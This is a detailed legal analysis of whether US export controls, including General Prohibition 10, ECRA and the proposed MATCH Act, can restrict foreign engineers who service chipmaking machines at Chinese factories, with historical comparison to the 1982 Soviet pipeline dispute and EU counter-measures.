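Under the EAR, a person can "release" technology to a foreigner without explaining it, by letting them inspect an item in a way that reveals it. If a Dutch company shows controlled American technology to a Chinese citizen who works in its Dutch office, BIS generally treats this as a reexport to China. It is called a "deemed reexport" because nothing has physically gone there.

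The rules make exceptions for regular employees, some of which require the employer to screen staff for ties to arms-embargoed countries. BIS also excludes deemed exports and deemed reexports from its countrywide controls on advanced chipmaking machines and related technology. These provisions mostly affect whom a toolmaker may train at home. They do not exempt an engineer who travels to a Chinese factory and teaches its staff a controlled American procedure, because she is taking the technology to China.

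Dutch know-how is generally outside these rules, unless it is mixed with controlled American technology worth more than 25 per cent of the total. A company must file a one-time report with BIS before relying on this 25 per cent allowance. Other direct product rules also bring some know-how under US jurisdiction, for example if it is controlled for national security and derives from certain American technology.

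In January 2025 BIS listed more technology for improving deep ultraviolet machines, including know-how that lets a machine print smaller features or align one layer more precisely with the next. The listing restricts American technology that an engineer might use to upgrade an older machine, but it does not make a Dutch company's own methods subject to the EAR.

### What if someone broke the law to get the machine?

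General Prohibition 10 comes closest to a US ban on foreign servicing. It forbids people to sell, move, finance, store, use "or otherwise service" an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. No licence exception is available. In the text of 15 April 2026, the prohibition applies to anyone, whereas General Prohibition 7, which covers support for weapons programmes and military intelligence, is expressly limited to US persons.

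The Bureau of Industry and Security reads "otherwise service" as covering more than handling a shipment. In December 2024 it warned that a supplier with doubts about a machine's licence history could violate section 764.2(e) of the EAR by agreeing to service, install or upgrade the machine. An older copy of that section from the legal publisher Chan Robles uses almost the same list of verbs as General Prohibition 10. A defence lawyer might still argue for the narrower meaning, since "otherwise service" comes at the end of a list that includes transporting and forwarding.

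The EAR's broad definition of knowledge applies here too, so a toolmaker cannot avoid the prohibition by refusing to look at suspicious records. BIS has added warning signs about customers as well as machines. One is a new customer whose senior managers or process engineers overlap with those of an Entity List company. Another is a request for a service that the supplier designed for a customer now on the list.

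Even after a lawful sale, reselling a machine within China or moving it from ordinary to advanced chip production can require a licence. If the owner does either without a required licence, an engineer who knows about it may be unable to service the machine legally.

General Prohibition 10 does not apply if the machine is outside US jurisdiction or nobody has violated US export law. A breach of Dutch law alone would not trigger it, although BIS treats doubts about a foreign licence as a red flag. The prohibition therefore does not affect most foreign servicing of lawfully exported machines. The MATCH Act, which Congress placed in its defence bill text on 8 December 2026, would also use this prohibition.

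Section 764.2 also makes people liable if they cause, aid or conspire in a violation. A Dutch company could cause one by lying to an American supplier about where a part was going. A foreign engineer could aid one by helping an American colleague with a repair that required the American to have a licence. In each case, the government must show an underlying violation. If the engineer works alone on a lawful machine and supplies nothing subject to the EAR, there is no violation for her to aid.

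BIS took a broad view of General Prohibition 10 in its May 2025 guidance on Ascend chips, the AI processors that Huawei designs. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the guidance as a warning that using the chips could lead to violations. A Chinese chip can be subject to the EAR if its production relied on American design software or manufacturing equipment. If somebody made or transferred the chip without a required US licence, a later owner who knows this may violate General Prohibition 10 by using it, even if the owner is not American and bought it from another foreign company.

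The same reasoning would cover an engineer who maintains a server containing such chips. However, the guidance did not change the regulations, so BIS would still have to prove in each case that the chips were subject to the EAR, that a violation had occurred and that the person knew about it.

### Can BIS simply send a foreign company a letter?

BIS can send is-informed notices to foreign companies. In January 2025 it added a provision on foreign-made items to the direct product rules. Under the text of 17 August 2026, BIS can tell any person that a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR under those rules, and which licence requirements apply to it.

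A letter is useful when a company disputes whether its product relies on American technology. It also removes doubt about what the company knows. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the provision as clarifying its power over items that already meet one of the direct product rules. BIS cannot use it to claim authority over an item with no qualifying link to the United States.

The provision also covers only items. BIS could write to a Dutch toolmaker about a replacement module, and it might be able to use its separate notice power under section 744.23 to require a licence despite a partner exemption. Neither power mentions a foreign company's labour. The notice power in section 744.6 covers services, but only those of US persons.

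### Can BIS control a service through hardware?

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule covering cloud computing. A Chinese company can train an AI model on chips in another country without importing any of them, because it can buy the use of somebody else's computers as a service. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around restrictions on shipping chips.

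The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), it required a licence for advanced computing items in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The control applies to the hardware, so BIS can restrict the service without claiming authority over every foreign cloud worker. A data centre that used only hardware outside US jurisdiction would not be covered.

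BIS had already used a similar method for chip factories. In December 2024 it created the Restricted Fabrication Facility exception, which lets suppliers send less sensitive equipment to certain older factories without an individual licence. At the time, only one organisation was eligible. Suppliers may not use the exception to install, maintain or repair specified advanced machines that the factory already has. They must also notify BIS 45 days before a shipment, report within 30 days when equipment is installed, and confirm every year that the factory is not using the equipment for advanced chips.

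These conditions restrict maintenance by restricting what the supplier can deliver for it. They work when a repair needs a part subject to the EAR, or when a new machine needs a licence to which BIS can attach conditions. They have much less effect on an older foreign machine that a foreign engineer can repair with her own tools.

### What could the Dutch engineer do at an advanced factory?

Suppose the engineer lives in the Netherlands, has no US residence status and works for a Dutch-owned toolmaker. She is servicing an immersion DUV machine for a Footnote 5 company that makes advanced logic chips in China. Assume that the Netherlands is on the list of partner countries and that the machine arrived lawfully, except in visit (d).

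| Test | (a) Advice alone | (b) Replacement module | (c) US-made software update | (d) Unlawfully shipped machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign direct product rule | No goods supplied | Applies if the module is in a covered category and has a qualifying US link, such as a chip | Not needed, because the software is already subject to the EAR | May be what makes the machine subject to the EAR |
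| De minimis rule | Not relevant to purely Dutch know-how | 20 per cent, so below 25 per cent but above zero | No allowance for software sent separately | May be what makes the machine subject to the EAR |
| Release of technology | No US technology released | None | None, unless she also explains US technology | None needed |
| General Prohibition 10 | No violation | No violation | Applies if she knows the required licence is missing | Applies to servicing |
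| Causing or aiding | No violation to aid | No violation to aid | Possible if there is no licence | Possible |
| BIS letter | Cannot cover her labour under the item rules | Could cover the module if it is subject to the EAR | Could confirm that a licence is needed | Could remove doubt about the violation |
| Result | No US licence | Generally no US licence from the Netherlands | US licence | No servicing without BIS authorisation |

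In visit (a), she inspects the machine and recommends a different cleaning schedule. She uses only her company's Dutch know-how, which contains no controlled American technology. She supplies no item subject to the EAR, so she needs no US licence, even if her advice greatly increases the factory's output. She would need a licence to explain to the factory a controlled repair procedure that her company received from an American supplier, because that procedure is technology subject to the EAR.

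The module in visit (b) costs 400,000 euros and contains 80,000 euros of controlled US content. That is 20 per cent, so the module is not subject to the EAR under the ordinary 25 per cent test. It would be if the controlled content exceeded 100,000 euros.

A zero threshold would change the result, but it applies only if the module is in one of the covered equipment categories and contains a US-made chip from the specified parts of the control list. It does not apply if the module's only American content is valves and lenses. The foreign direct product rule might still apply if the module contains a chip from Taiwan or South Korea, because a factory there probably used American equipment to make it.

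Even if the module is subject to the EAR, the Dutch company generally needs no US licence to send it from the Netherlands. But if the module is in category 3B993 and comes from general stock in China, supplying it to this factory is a change of user, which requires a licence. Once the module has arrived lawfully, the EAR do not restrict the engineer's work in fitting it.

In visit (c), she brings an update that an American company wrote. It is subject to the EAR whatever its value, and her employer needs a licence to supply it to the Footnote 5 company, even over the internet from the Netherlands. If Dutch programmers wrote the update and included some controlled American code, the 25 per cent test would apply to the value of the software. The December 2024 direct product rules would not apply, because software is not a commodity.

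In visit (d), a trader bought the machine from another factory and moved it without the BIS licence it needed, and the engineer knows this. If the machine is subject to the EAR, General Prohibition 10 forbids her to service it, even if she brings no parts and uses only Dutch know-how. This is the only one of the four visits where US law restricts her labour itself. The prohibition would not apply if she did not know of the violation and had not ignored any warning signs.

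### What are the penalties?

The Export Control Reform Act sets the maximum civil penalty for each violation at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a wilful violation, a court can impose a criminal fine of up to $1 million and sentence an individual to up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also deny export privileges. Losing access to American parts could cost a foreign toolmaker that depends on them more than the fine.

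Three recent cases show how BIS applies the rules, although none concerned services alone. In February 2026, Applied Materials settled a case involving machines for SMIC. The company had moved some assembly and testing to South Korea to avoid losing business after BIS added a customer to the Entity List. Its compliance staff decided that the work there had "substantially transformed" the machines into Korean products. Miller & Chevalier explain that this test comes from import law and is not in the EAR.

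Applied Materials' Korean affiliate sent, or tried to send, about $126.3 million worth of machines to SMIC between November 2020 and July 2022, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*. BIS treated the machines as American. The penalty of about $252 million was twice the machines' value, the most the law allowed.

The German engineering company Bosch paid about $36 million in a case BIS announced in June 2026. Two of its German subsidiaries had supplied sensors and automotive software for Huawei without US licences. The products were subject to the EAR partly because the subsidiaries used chipmaking equipment that was a direct product of US technology or software. Bosch reported the violations voluntarily, and the Justice Department declined to bring criminal charges.

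BIS applied General Prohibition 10 in the July 2025 case against Cadence, an American company that makes chip-design software. Cadence had supplied a customer that BIS said was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. Cadence's lawyers noticed the connection and worked to end the relationship, but the company then exported to an associated organisation. BIS said those later exports violated General Prohibition 10. Cadence agreed to combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million for these and other violations, including unlicensed exports of hardware and chip-design technology.

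These companies had businesses that the US government could penalise. An individual engineer in the Netherlands may have no American assets and never travel to the United States, which makes enforcement harder. The EAR allow BIS to investigate abroad, but its officials must take due care in the host country and follow local law as far as possible. BIS would probably put pressure on the engineer's employer first.

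## Does US law allow direct control of services by foreign nationals?

Under the regulations in force in August 2026, a Dutch engineer who works on a lawfully exported machine using only her company's own know-how needs no US licence. BIS could change those regulations, but only within the limits of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The Act probably does not let BIS require a licence for a foreigner's labour or advice when no item under US jurisdiction is involved.

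Congress could grant the power to directly control services by foreign nationals. Other governments would probably dispute it under international law, as they did in 1982 when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline.

### What did Congress authorise?

The main provision is 50 U.S.C. 4812. In the April 2026 print of the U.S. Code's *§ 4812. Authority of the President*, it directs the President to control:

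- the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items subject to US jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons"
- "the activities of United States persons, wherever located", if they relate to certain weapons, foreign maritime nuclear projects, or foreign military, security or intelligence services

Congress addressed items and activities in the same sentence but mentioned foreign persons only in the part about items. Courts usually treat a contrast that close as deliberate. Because a repair is an activity, neither part of the sentence covers a repair by an engineer who is not a US person and moves no item.

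The same division appears throughout the rest of the Act. The statement of policy in section 4811 of the U.S. Code refers to "specific activities of United States persons". Section 4813, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* as printed in September 2024, requires only US persons to get licences for installation, maintenance, repair and other services connected with weapons. It also allows BIS to inform "persons" in general that they need a licence to export, but only "United States persons" that they need one to engage in an activity.

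Congress has also written a servicing ban that binds foreigners. The ban, which underlies General Prohibition 10, appears in ECRA's list of unlawful acts but depends on a violation involving an item under US jurisdiction.

### Could BIS rely on its general powers?

Section 4813(a)(16) lets the Commerce Secretary take any other action that is necessary to carry out the Act and "not otherwise prohibited by law". This is the best statutory text BIS has for controlling foreign nationals' services directly. BIS could argue that controls on chipmaking machines achieve little if foreign engineers keep the machines running, and that nothing in the Act forbids it to regulate those engineers.

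The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used the general clause to fill a gap before. In January 2021, it wanted to restrict Americans' help to foreign military intelligence services. Section 4812 included those services among the subjects to control, but the detailed licensing provision in section 4813(d) left them out, so BIS relied on the general clause. Congress had already named both the people and the subject, so BIS only had to add a licence requirement. A rule on foreign engineers would lack that starting point because section 4812 does not mention foreigners' activities.

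The Bureau of Industry and Security has also acted as if section 4812 sets the limits of its authority. In its July 2024 proposal on foreign armed forces, it relied on the December 2022 amendment to that section. Congress would not have needed to pass that amendment if the general clause could add whatever section 4812 omits.

BIS could also influence a foreign company's services indirectly by attaching conditions to a licence, which section 4813(a)(5) expressly allows it to impose on foreign persons. For example, it could license American parts to a Dutch toolmaker on condition that the company stopped servicing certain factories. BIS might first have to require a licence for parts that can now be exported to the Netherlands without one.

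The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also put a foreign service company on the Entity List. BIS says it needs reasonable cause to believe that a company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The company's repairs would remain legal under US law, but it would need a licence for American supplies. For a toolmaker that depends on American parts, the threat of being listed might work as well as a ban on repairs.

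### Why did the House want new words for cloud computing?

On 12 January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to cloud computing. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that BIS did not consider the provision of cloud computing services to be an export. The bill is some evidence that Congress does not read ECRA as already giving BIS this authority.

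The bill would add a third subject to section 4812(a), foreign persons' remote access to items under US jurisdiction. It would also insert "remote access" into the sections on licences, notices and penalties. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, said that physical export controls did not apply to remote access. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said the laws "do not explicitly cover" it.

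If members had thought the general clause already covered any service involving a controlled item, they would have had little reason to write these provisions. But courts give limited weight to what a later Congress thinks an earlier one meant, and these provisions came from only one chamber. Congress also sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres did not settle the question, because it controls the hardware.

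The bill might affect servicing, although the members who spoke were concerned with AI chips. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to access an item from a different location. A Dutch engineer who logs in from the Netherlands to a machine in Shanghai fits that definition if the machine is subject to US jurisdiction. The Commerce Secretary would also have to determine that use of the machine could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. The bill would not cover her if she repaired the machine by hand in Shanghai.

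The Senate referred the Remote Access Security Act to its Banking Committee (PolicySoup, *Remote Access Security Act*). It had not become law by 25 June 2026, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it and its Senate companion in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A different bill may become law first. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 4 December 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, and that the act also addressed Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres.

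### Would a court stop BIS?

If BIS tried to regulate foreign engineers, a company challenging the rule would have strong arguments but might struggle to get a court to decide them.

One argument against direct control relies on the presumption against extraterritoriality, under which American courts assume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. ECRA clearly applies abroad to items and to US persons "wherever located". But in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that when a statute has some foreign reach, courts should limit that reach to what the statute provides. On this argument, ECRA's express rules on foreigners' exports do not imply a power over foreigners' labour.

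The company could also cite *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of a statute merely because the text is ambiguous. The decision may help less than it appears to, because it rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them, and ECRA is largely exempt from that law. Congress can also leave a judgement to an agency, and the word "necessary" in the general clause gives BIS some discretion. However, that discretion concerns what is necessary for national security, which is a different question from which people the Act covers.

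The larger obstacle is the exemption in the U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure*, which excludes functions under ECRA's export control provisions from ordinary judicial review and public consultation. A company therefore cannot bring the usual lawsuit asking a judge to strike down a rule as arbitrary or beyond the agency's authority. The exemption goes back at least to the Export Administration Act of 1979. A report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that this act was the only major export control statute that shielded the Commerce Department from this kind of review.

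In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio tried to widen a related exemption under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) with a notice that treated trade as a foreign affairs function. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected courts to decide how far that exemption extends. A former official thought the notice would make little immediate difference to export controls, which already had their own exemption.

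Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency has plainly exceeded its powers. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), an appeals court ruled against the Commerce Secretary in an export case even though the law at the time made his decision final. The Secretary had reversed an administrative judge's order, but the statute allowed him only to affirm, modify or vacate it.

More recent cases favour the government. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, sued after BIS put it on the Entity List over forced labour. The listing power in section 4813(a)(2) refers to a policy paragraph on weapons, terrorism and military threats that does not mention human rights. In 2022 an appeals court nevertheless found the company unlikely to succeed, because the omission was not a clear prohibition. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court again stressed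 that such claims rarely succeed.

Section 4812 omits foreign engineers much as the listing provision omits human rights. BIS could therefore keep its rule even if it had the weaker reading of the statute, because the company would have to show a clear violation. The company's argument is better than Esquel's, since Congress expressly included foreign persons in one half of a sentence and left them out of the other, but it still relies on the statute's silence.

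A company could instead break the rule and defend itself when the government sought a penalty. ECRA's exemption does not remove the hearing required for civil penalties, and in a criminal case the judge would have to decide whether the Act covered the conduct. Few toolmakers would take that risk, because BIS could restrict their access to American parts while the case continued.

### Could the President use emergency powers instead?

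The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President block property and prohibit many kinds of transaction after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. ECRA generally leaves other export control laws intact and requires officials to coordinate with those who run sanctions, according to the U.S. Code's *§ 4825. Effect on other acts*. A President could therefore use IEEPA alongside the export rules.

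IEEPA covers services more easily than ECRA does, because it applies to transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. But the person or the property must still be subject to US jurisdiction. A repair by a Dutch company for a Chinese factory, paid for in euros, does not obviously meet that requirement. The Supreme Court has also shown that it will enforce the Act's limits, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

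Payment in dollars can provide a connection to the United States, because banks usually clear dollar payments there. In 2017 the Singapore company CSE Global and a subsidiary agreed to pay about $12 million after using dollars for business connected with Iran. The US Treasury said the subsidiary had caused American banks to violate the sanctions. The same theory could apply to a Dutch repair bill if the United States first banned its banks from handling payments for the factory. The toolmaker could avoid that risk by charging in euros.

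Secondary sanctions do not need that link. The government threatens to freeze the foreigner's American assets and prohibit Americans from dealing with her if she continues, rather than ordering her to stop. Executive Order 13382, from June 2005, already allows such sanctions on people who provide technological support or services to organisations sanctioned for spreading weapons of mass destruction. A new order could name advanced Chinese chip factories and allow sanctions on anyone who materially assists them.

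Such threats can stop a service quickly. In December 2019 Congress authorised sanctions on companies whose ships were laying Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. Allseas, the Swiss-based contractor doing most of the work, suspended it almost at once. Russian ships later took over and completed the pipeline in September 2021, so the threat only delayed the project.

Sanctions on a toolmaker would also be very costly for the United States. If the government blocked ASML, American chipmakers could no longer buy from or pay the company whose lithography machines they use, and ASML's American operations would suffer. The threat is more believable against a small repair firm, or if the penalty is limited, such as a ban on visas or certain purchases. But a small firm with no American business may care least about those limited penalties.

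Congress has a middle option that it has already used against Iran. Since 2012, US sanctions have prohibited foreign companies owned or controlled by Americans from doing business with Iran that would be illegal for their parent companies. A similar law on chip servicing could bind the overseas subsidiaries of American toolmakers. It would not cover ASML or Tokyo Electron, and it would revive the dispute that damaged relations with Europe in 1982.

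### When may a state regulate foreigners abroad?

International law distinguishes between making a rule and enforcing it. The United States cannot send officials to question an engineer in the Netherlands without Dutch consent. It can make rules for her only if it has a genuine connection to her or to what she does. States usually rely on one of four types of connection.

| Basis | What it normally requires | The Dutch engineer's service call |
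|---|---|---|
| Territory | Some of the conduct happens in the regulating state | No connection if she works in China or the Netherlands. There would be one if she did part of the work in the United States. |
| Nationality | The person or company belongs to the regulating state | No connection. Her employer is Dutch if it is incorporated and based in the Netherlands. |
| Effects | Foreign conduct has substantial and direct effects inside the regulating state | Weak. Any harm depends on what the factory makes, who buys it and how they use it. |
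| Protection | Foreign conduct threatens the state's security or essential functions, as with espionage or counterfeiting its currency | Arguable if the factory supplies the Chinese armed forces, much weaker if it makes phone chips. |

In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice linked a company's nationality to its place of incorporation and registered office, not to its shareholders. Under that test, an Applied Materials subsidiary incorporated in the Netherlands is Dutch, even though its parent is American.

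The protective principle is the best argument for US jurisdiction. The weapons rationale for the chip controls is closer to the core of national security than most trade disputes are. The Netherlands and Japan also control advanced chipmaking machines, so they cannot easily dismiss the concern as an American invention. But states have traditionally used the principle for a short list of serious offences. If repairing any machine in an advanced factory counted as one, a government could claim jurisdiction over most work that strengthened a rival's economy.

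Since *Murray v. The Charming Betsy* (1804), US courts have avoided reading an unclear statute in a way that violates international law if another reading is possible. This gives a foreign company another reason to argue that the general clause in section 4813 does not cover its engineers. The rule would not help the company if Congress clearly named such engineers.

### What happened in the 1982 pipeline dispute?

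In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline of about 4,500 kilometres to carry Siberian gas towards Western Europe. European banks were helping finance it, and European companies had contracts to supply turbines and compressors. Many of the turbines relied on parts or designs from General Electric, an American company.

Poland's communist government imposed martial law on 13 December 1981. President Ronald Reagan blamed Moscow and restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union at the end of that month. European companies continued to supply a Soviet gas pipeline. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the restrictions to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and to those that made equipment under American technology licences. The rules applied even if a company had received the technology lawfully and signed its Soviet contract before the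 restrictions existed.

The European Community protested formally on 12 August. It argued that the rules violated international law because they regulated companies that were neither American nor in the United States. It also argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so American technology did not give Washington jurisdiction over its users abroad. That objection would apply equally to the foreign direct product rule, on which BIS now relies heavily.

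European governments then ordered their companies to ignore the US controls. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to forbid four companies, including the turbine maker John Brown, from complying. France used requisition powers against Dresser France, whose Texas parent company had told it to stop work on compressors for the pipeline. Three compressors left Le Havre by ship on 26 August.

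The Commerce Department responded the same day by cutting off Dresser France and its French customer, Creusot-Loire, from American goods and technology. It later narrowed the ban to oil and gas products. In September and October it took similar action against Italian, British and West German companies. Dresser sued, but a federal court in Washington refused to intervene immediately, and the dispute ended before any court decided whether the rules were lawful.

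A Dutch court ruled on the American restrictions in a contract dispute. The French company Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect ground vibrations and help to find oil and gas, from Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company whose ultimate parent was Geosource, in Houston. The geophones were for delivery to the Soviet Union. Sensor refused to deliver them because of the restrictions, and the buyer asked the district court in The Hague for an urgent order.

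The president of the court ruled for the buyer on 17 September 1982. He found that Dutch law governed the contract and then considered whether the American rules should nevertheless excuse Sensor, testing them against the bases of jurisdiction in international law:

- Nationality did not justify the rules because Sensor was a Dutch company. A 1956 treaty between the Netherlands and the United States also treated companies as belonging to the country under whose laws they were formed.
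- Protection did not justify them because the United States was pursuing a foreign policy aim, not defending its security or another essential state interest.
- Effects did not justify them because exporting geophones from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union had no direct and unlawful effect inside the United States.

He ordered Sensor to deliver the geophones or pay a daily penalty.

The judgment helps a Dutch engineer but does not settle her case. It was an urgent ruling by a single judge in a lower court, and it concerned goods rather than services. A court today might also give more weight to protection as a basis for jurisdiction, because the US restricts advanced chips for reasons directly related to military power. Her position on nationality is stronger than Sensor's if her employer has no American parent.

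Contract law has also changed. Under the EU's Rome I regulation, which covers contracts made since December 2009, a court may give effect to certain mandatory laws of the country where the contract is to be performed, which for a repair in Shanghai is China. In *Nikiforidis* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that judges may not apply other foreign mandatory laws as legal rules, but may consider them as facts if the law governing the contract allows it. A Dutch toolmaker could therefore still argue that American penalties made the repair impossible in practice. A contract clause allowing it to suspend work when export rules change would be safer.

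Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, announcing that the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union. France denied being party to any such agreement. Three years later Congress limited the President's power to use foreign policy controls to break existing export contracts.

European governments got equipment delivered despite American orders. But the United States was also able to punish companies without winning the legal argument, because those companies needed American supplies.

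### What could the EU do today?

The EU's blocking statute, adopted in 1996, is a more permanent version of the orders Britain issued in 1982. It forbids EU companies and residents to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex unless the European Commission gives permission. EU courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and companies can sue to recover losses the laws cause them. National governments set the penalties for complying with the listed laws without permission.

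The Commission last expanded the blocking statute's annex in 2018. The annex covers US measures on Cuba and Iran, but not ECRA or the EAR. The statute would therefore apply to a BIS rule on foreign engineers only if the Commission added that rule to the annex and neither the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, nor the European Parliament objected.

If the EU's blocking statute did apply, a toolmaker could face a Dutch penalty for stopping repairs and an American one for continuing. Experience with Iran suggests that many would stop anyway. The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project in 2018, even though the EU extended the statute that year to cover the restored American sanctions. A company can also give commercial reasons for leaving. In *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a company may end a contract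 without stating its reasons, but that if the evidence suggests it was obeying a law listed in the statute, it must prove otherwise.

The anti-coercion instrument, in force since 27 December 2023, targets foreign governments rather than European companies. It applies when a country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to pressure the EU or a member state into a particular policy choice. The Commission investigates, and the Council decides by qualified majority whether coercion has occurred. The EU must first try to negotiate. If that fails, it can respond with tariffs, limits on services or investment, exclusion from public contracts, or export restrictions.

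A US rule that required Dutch engineers to get licences might not meet that definition, because regulating a company differs from pressuring its government. A threat to penalise Dutch companies unless the Dutch government banned the same repairs would fit much better. Even then, the EU would need enough member states to accept the risk of a wider trade dispute with the United States.

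## What would the MATCH Act change for servicing?

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) probably does not let BIS require a licence for a foreign engineer's labour. The MATCH Act would order the US government to require a licence for servicing machines at China's most important chip factories, whatever the engineer's nationality, unless allied governments adopted similar controls first. The machine would still need some link to the United States, but the bill's drafts define that link so broadly that nearly every modern chipmaking machine would have one.

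The act was not law as of 9 December 2026. Congress had added it to the text of the annual defence bill the day before, and neither chamber had voted on that text.

### How did it get into the defence bill?

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April with ten co-sponsors, five from each party. He prepared a replacement for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's meeting on 22 April, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which gave allies more time and dropped the instruction to refuse servicing licences. In June he proposed adding much the same text to the House's defence bill through the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

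The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text the two chambers had negotiated on 8 December. That morning, the Dutch technology site IO+ still reported a possible delay (*U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). By the evening, the House and Senate drafts both included the MATCH Act, with identical wording, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026).

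Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that same week. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told them the December version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can currently buy.

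The versions differ most on how long allies would have and how BIS should treat applications to service machines.

| | April bill | June amendment | Defence bill text of 8 December, as Stan reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest waiver | 90 more days | 60 more days | Not mentioned |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no policy of denial stated | Licence, with no policy of denial mentioned |
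| Foreign-owned factories in China | Generally exempt if they already exist and stay foreign-owned | Same | Exempt |
| Lifetime | Five years | Five years | Five years |

The December text therefore appears to combine April's short deadline with June's softer treatment of servicing. If the President signed it on 20 December 2026, a 150-day deadline would fall on 19 May 2027 and a 240-day deadline on 17 August.

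### What would count as servicing?

The April and June drafts share one definition, which is much wider than anything in the current regulations. It covers any servicing of equipment or components, in person or remote. Its examples include installation, calibration and repair, but also software updates, diagnosis, training, technical assistance, "process adjustments" and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance".

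The MATCH Act would settle the cases that are hardest to classify under the current rules. An engineer who changes a machine's settings remotely is making a process adjustment, and one who reads its data and warns that a pump is about to fail is diagnosing. Nobody would have to work out afterwards how much know-how either engineer had passed on.

The definition covers only work that concerns equipment or its components, so it would not cover a consultant who helps a factory design a chip or find customers. General advice about production is harder to classify. Recommending a new recipe for one etching machine looks like a process adjustment, but advising on the order of steps across a whole production line may not count as servicing any particular machine.

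### What would the government have to do?

The June amendment sets out the process in the most detail. The head of BIS and the Secretary of State would run it, in coordination with the Secretaries of Energy and Defense.

1. As soon as the bill became law, they would start negotiating with allied governments.
2. Within 90 days, they would identify the "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and parts that China and other countries of concern cannot make in high volume to a comparable standard. They would also identify the factories that warrant controls.
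3. Within 120 days, they would report to Congress on the talks, including any further incentives that allies might need.
4. Within 240 days, they would either certify that every allied supplier country had adopted matching controls or give Congress a list of those that had not.
5. If they could not certify this, the Commerce Secretary would have to impose US controls, including a licence requirement for servicing.

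The April bill has the same sequence with shorter deadlines: 60 days for the review, 90 for a briefing to Congress and 150 for the certification.

An "allied supplier country" is any country that makes key equipment and is not a country of concern, whether or not it is a treaty ally. Countries of concern include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and could include other countries under a US arms embargo. Components count as equipment. The officials would have to consider parts such as lasers, optics and the light sources for deep ultraviolet machines, so a country that makes only one important part could hold up the certification for everyone.

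Suppose the Netherlands adopts every control but Japan does not. The officials could not certify that all suppliers had matched, so the Commerce Department would have to require a licence for all servicing at the key factories. Unlike the clauses on exports, the servicing clause is not limited to countries that fell short, so it would cover Dutch engineers even though their country had adopted every control. The officials could then lift or change the US controls for items exported from the Netherlands, but the draft would not require them to.

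### What would allies have to do about servicing?

Under the drafts, an allied government could pass the certification test without copying American rules word for word, because "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect" would also count. This matters for governments whose laws do not let them regulate repairs as Washington would prefer.

Under the June amendment, allies would also have to do less to pass the certification test than American diplomats would ask of them in negotiations. The diplomats would ask allies to license the servicing of every applicable item at the key factories. To pass the test, an ally must have countrywide controls on key equipment, which the amendment defines to include a licence requirement for servicing. It must also restrict exports of all other applicable items to the key factories, but this second requirement does not mention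 servicing.

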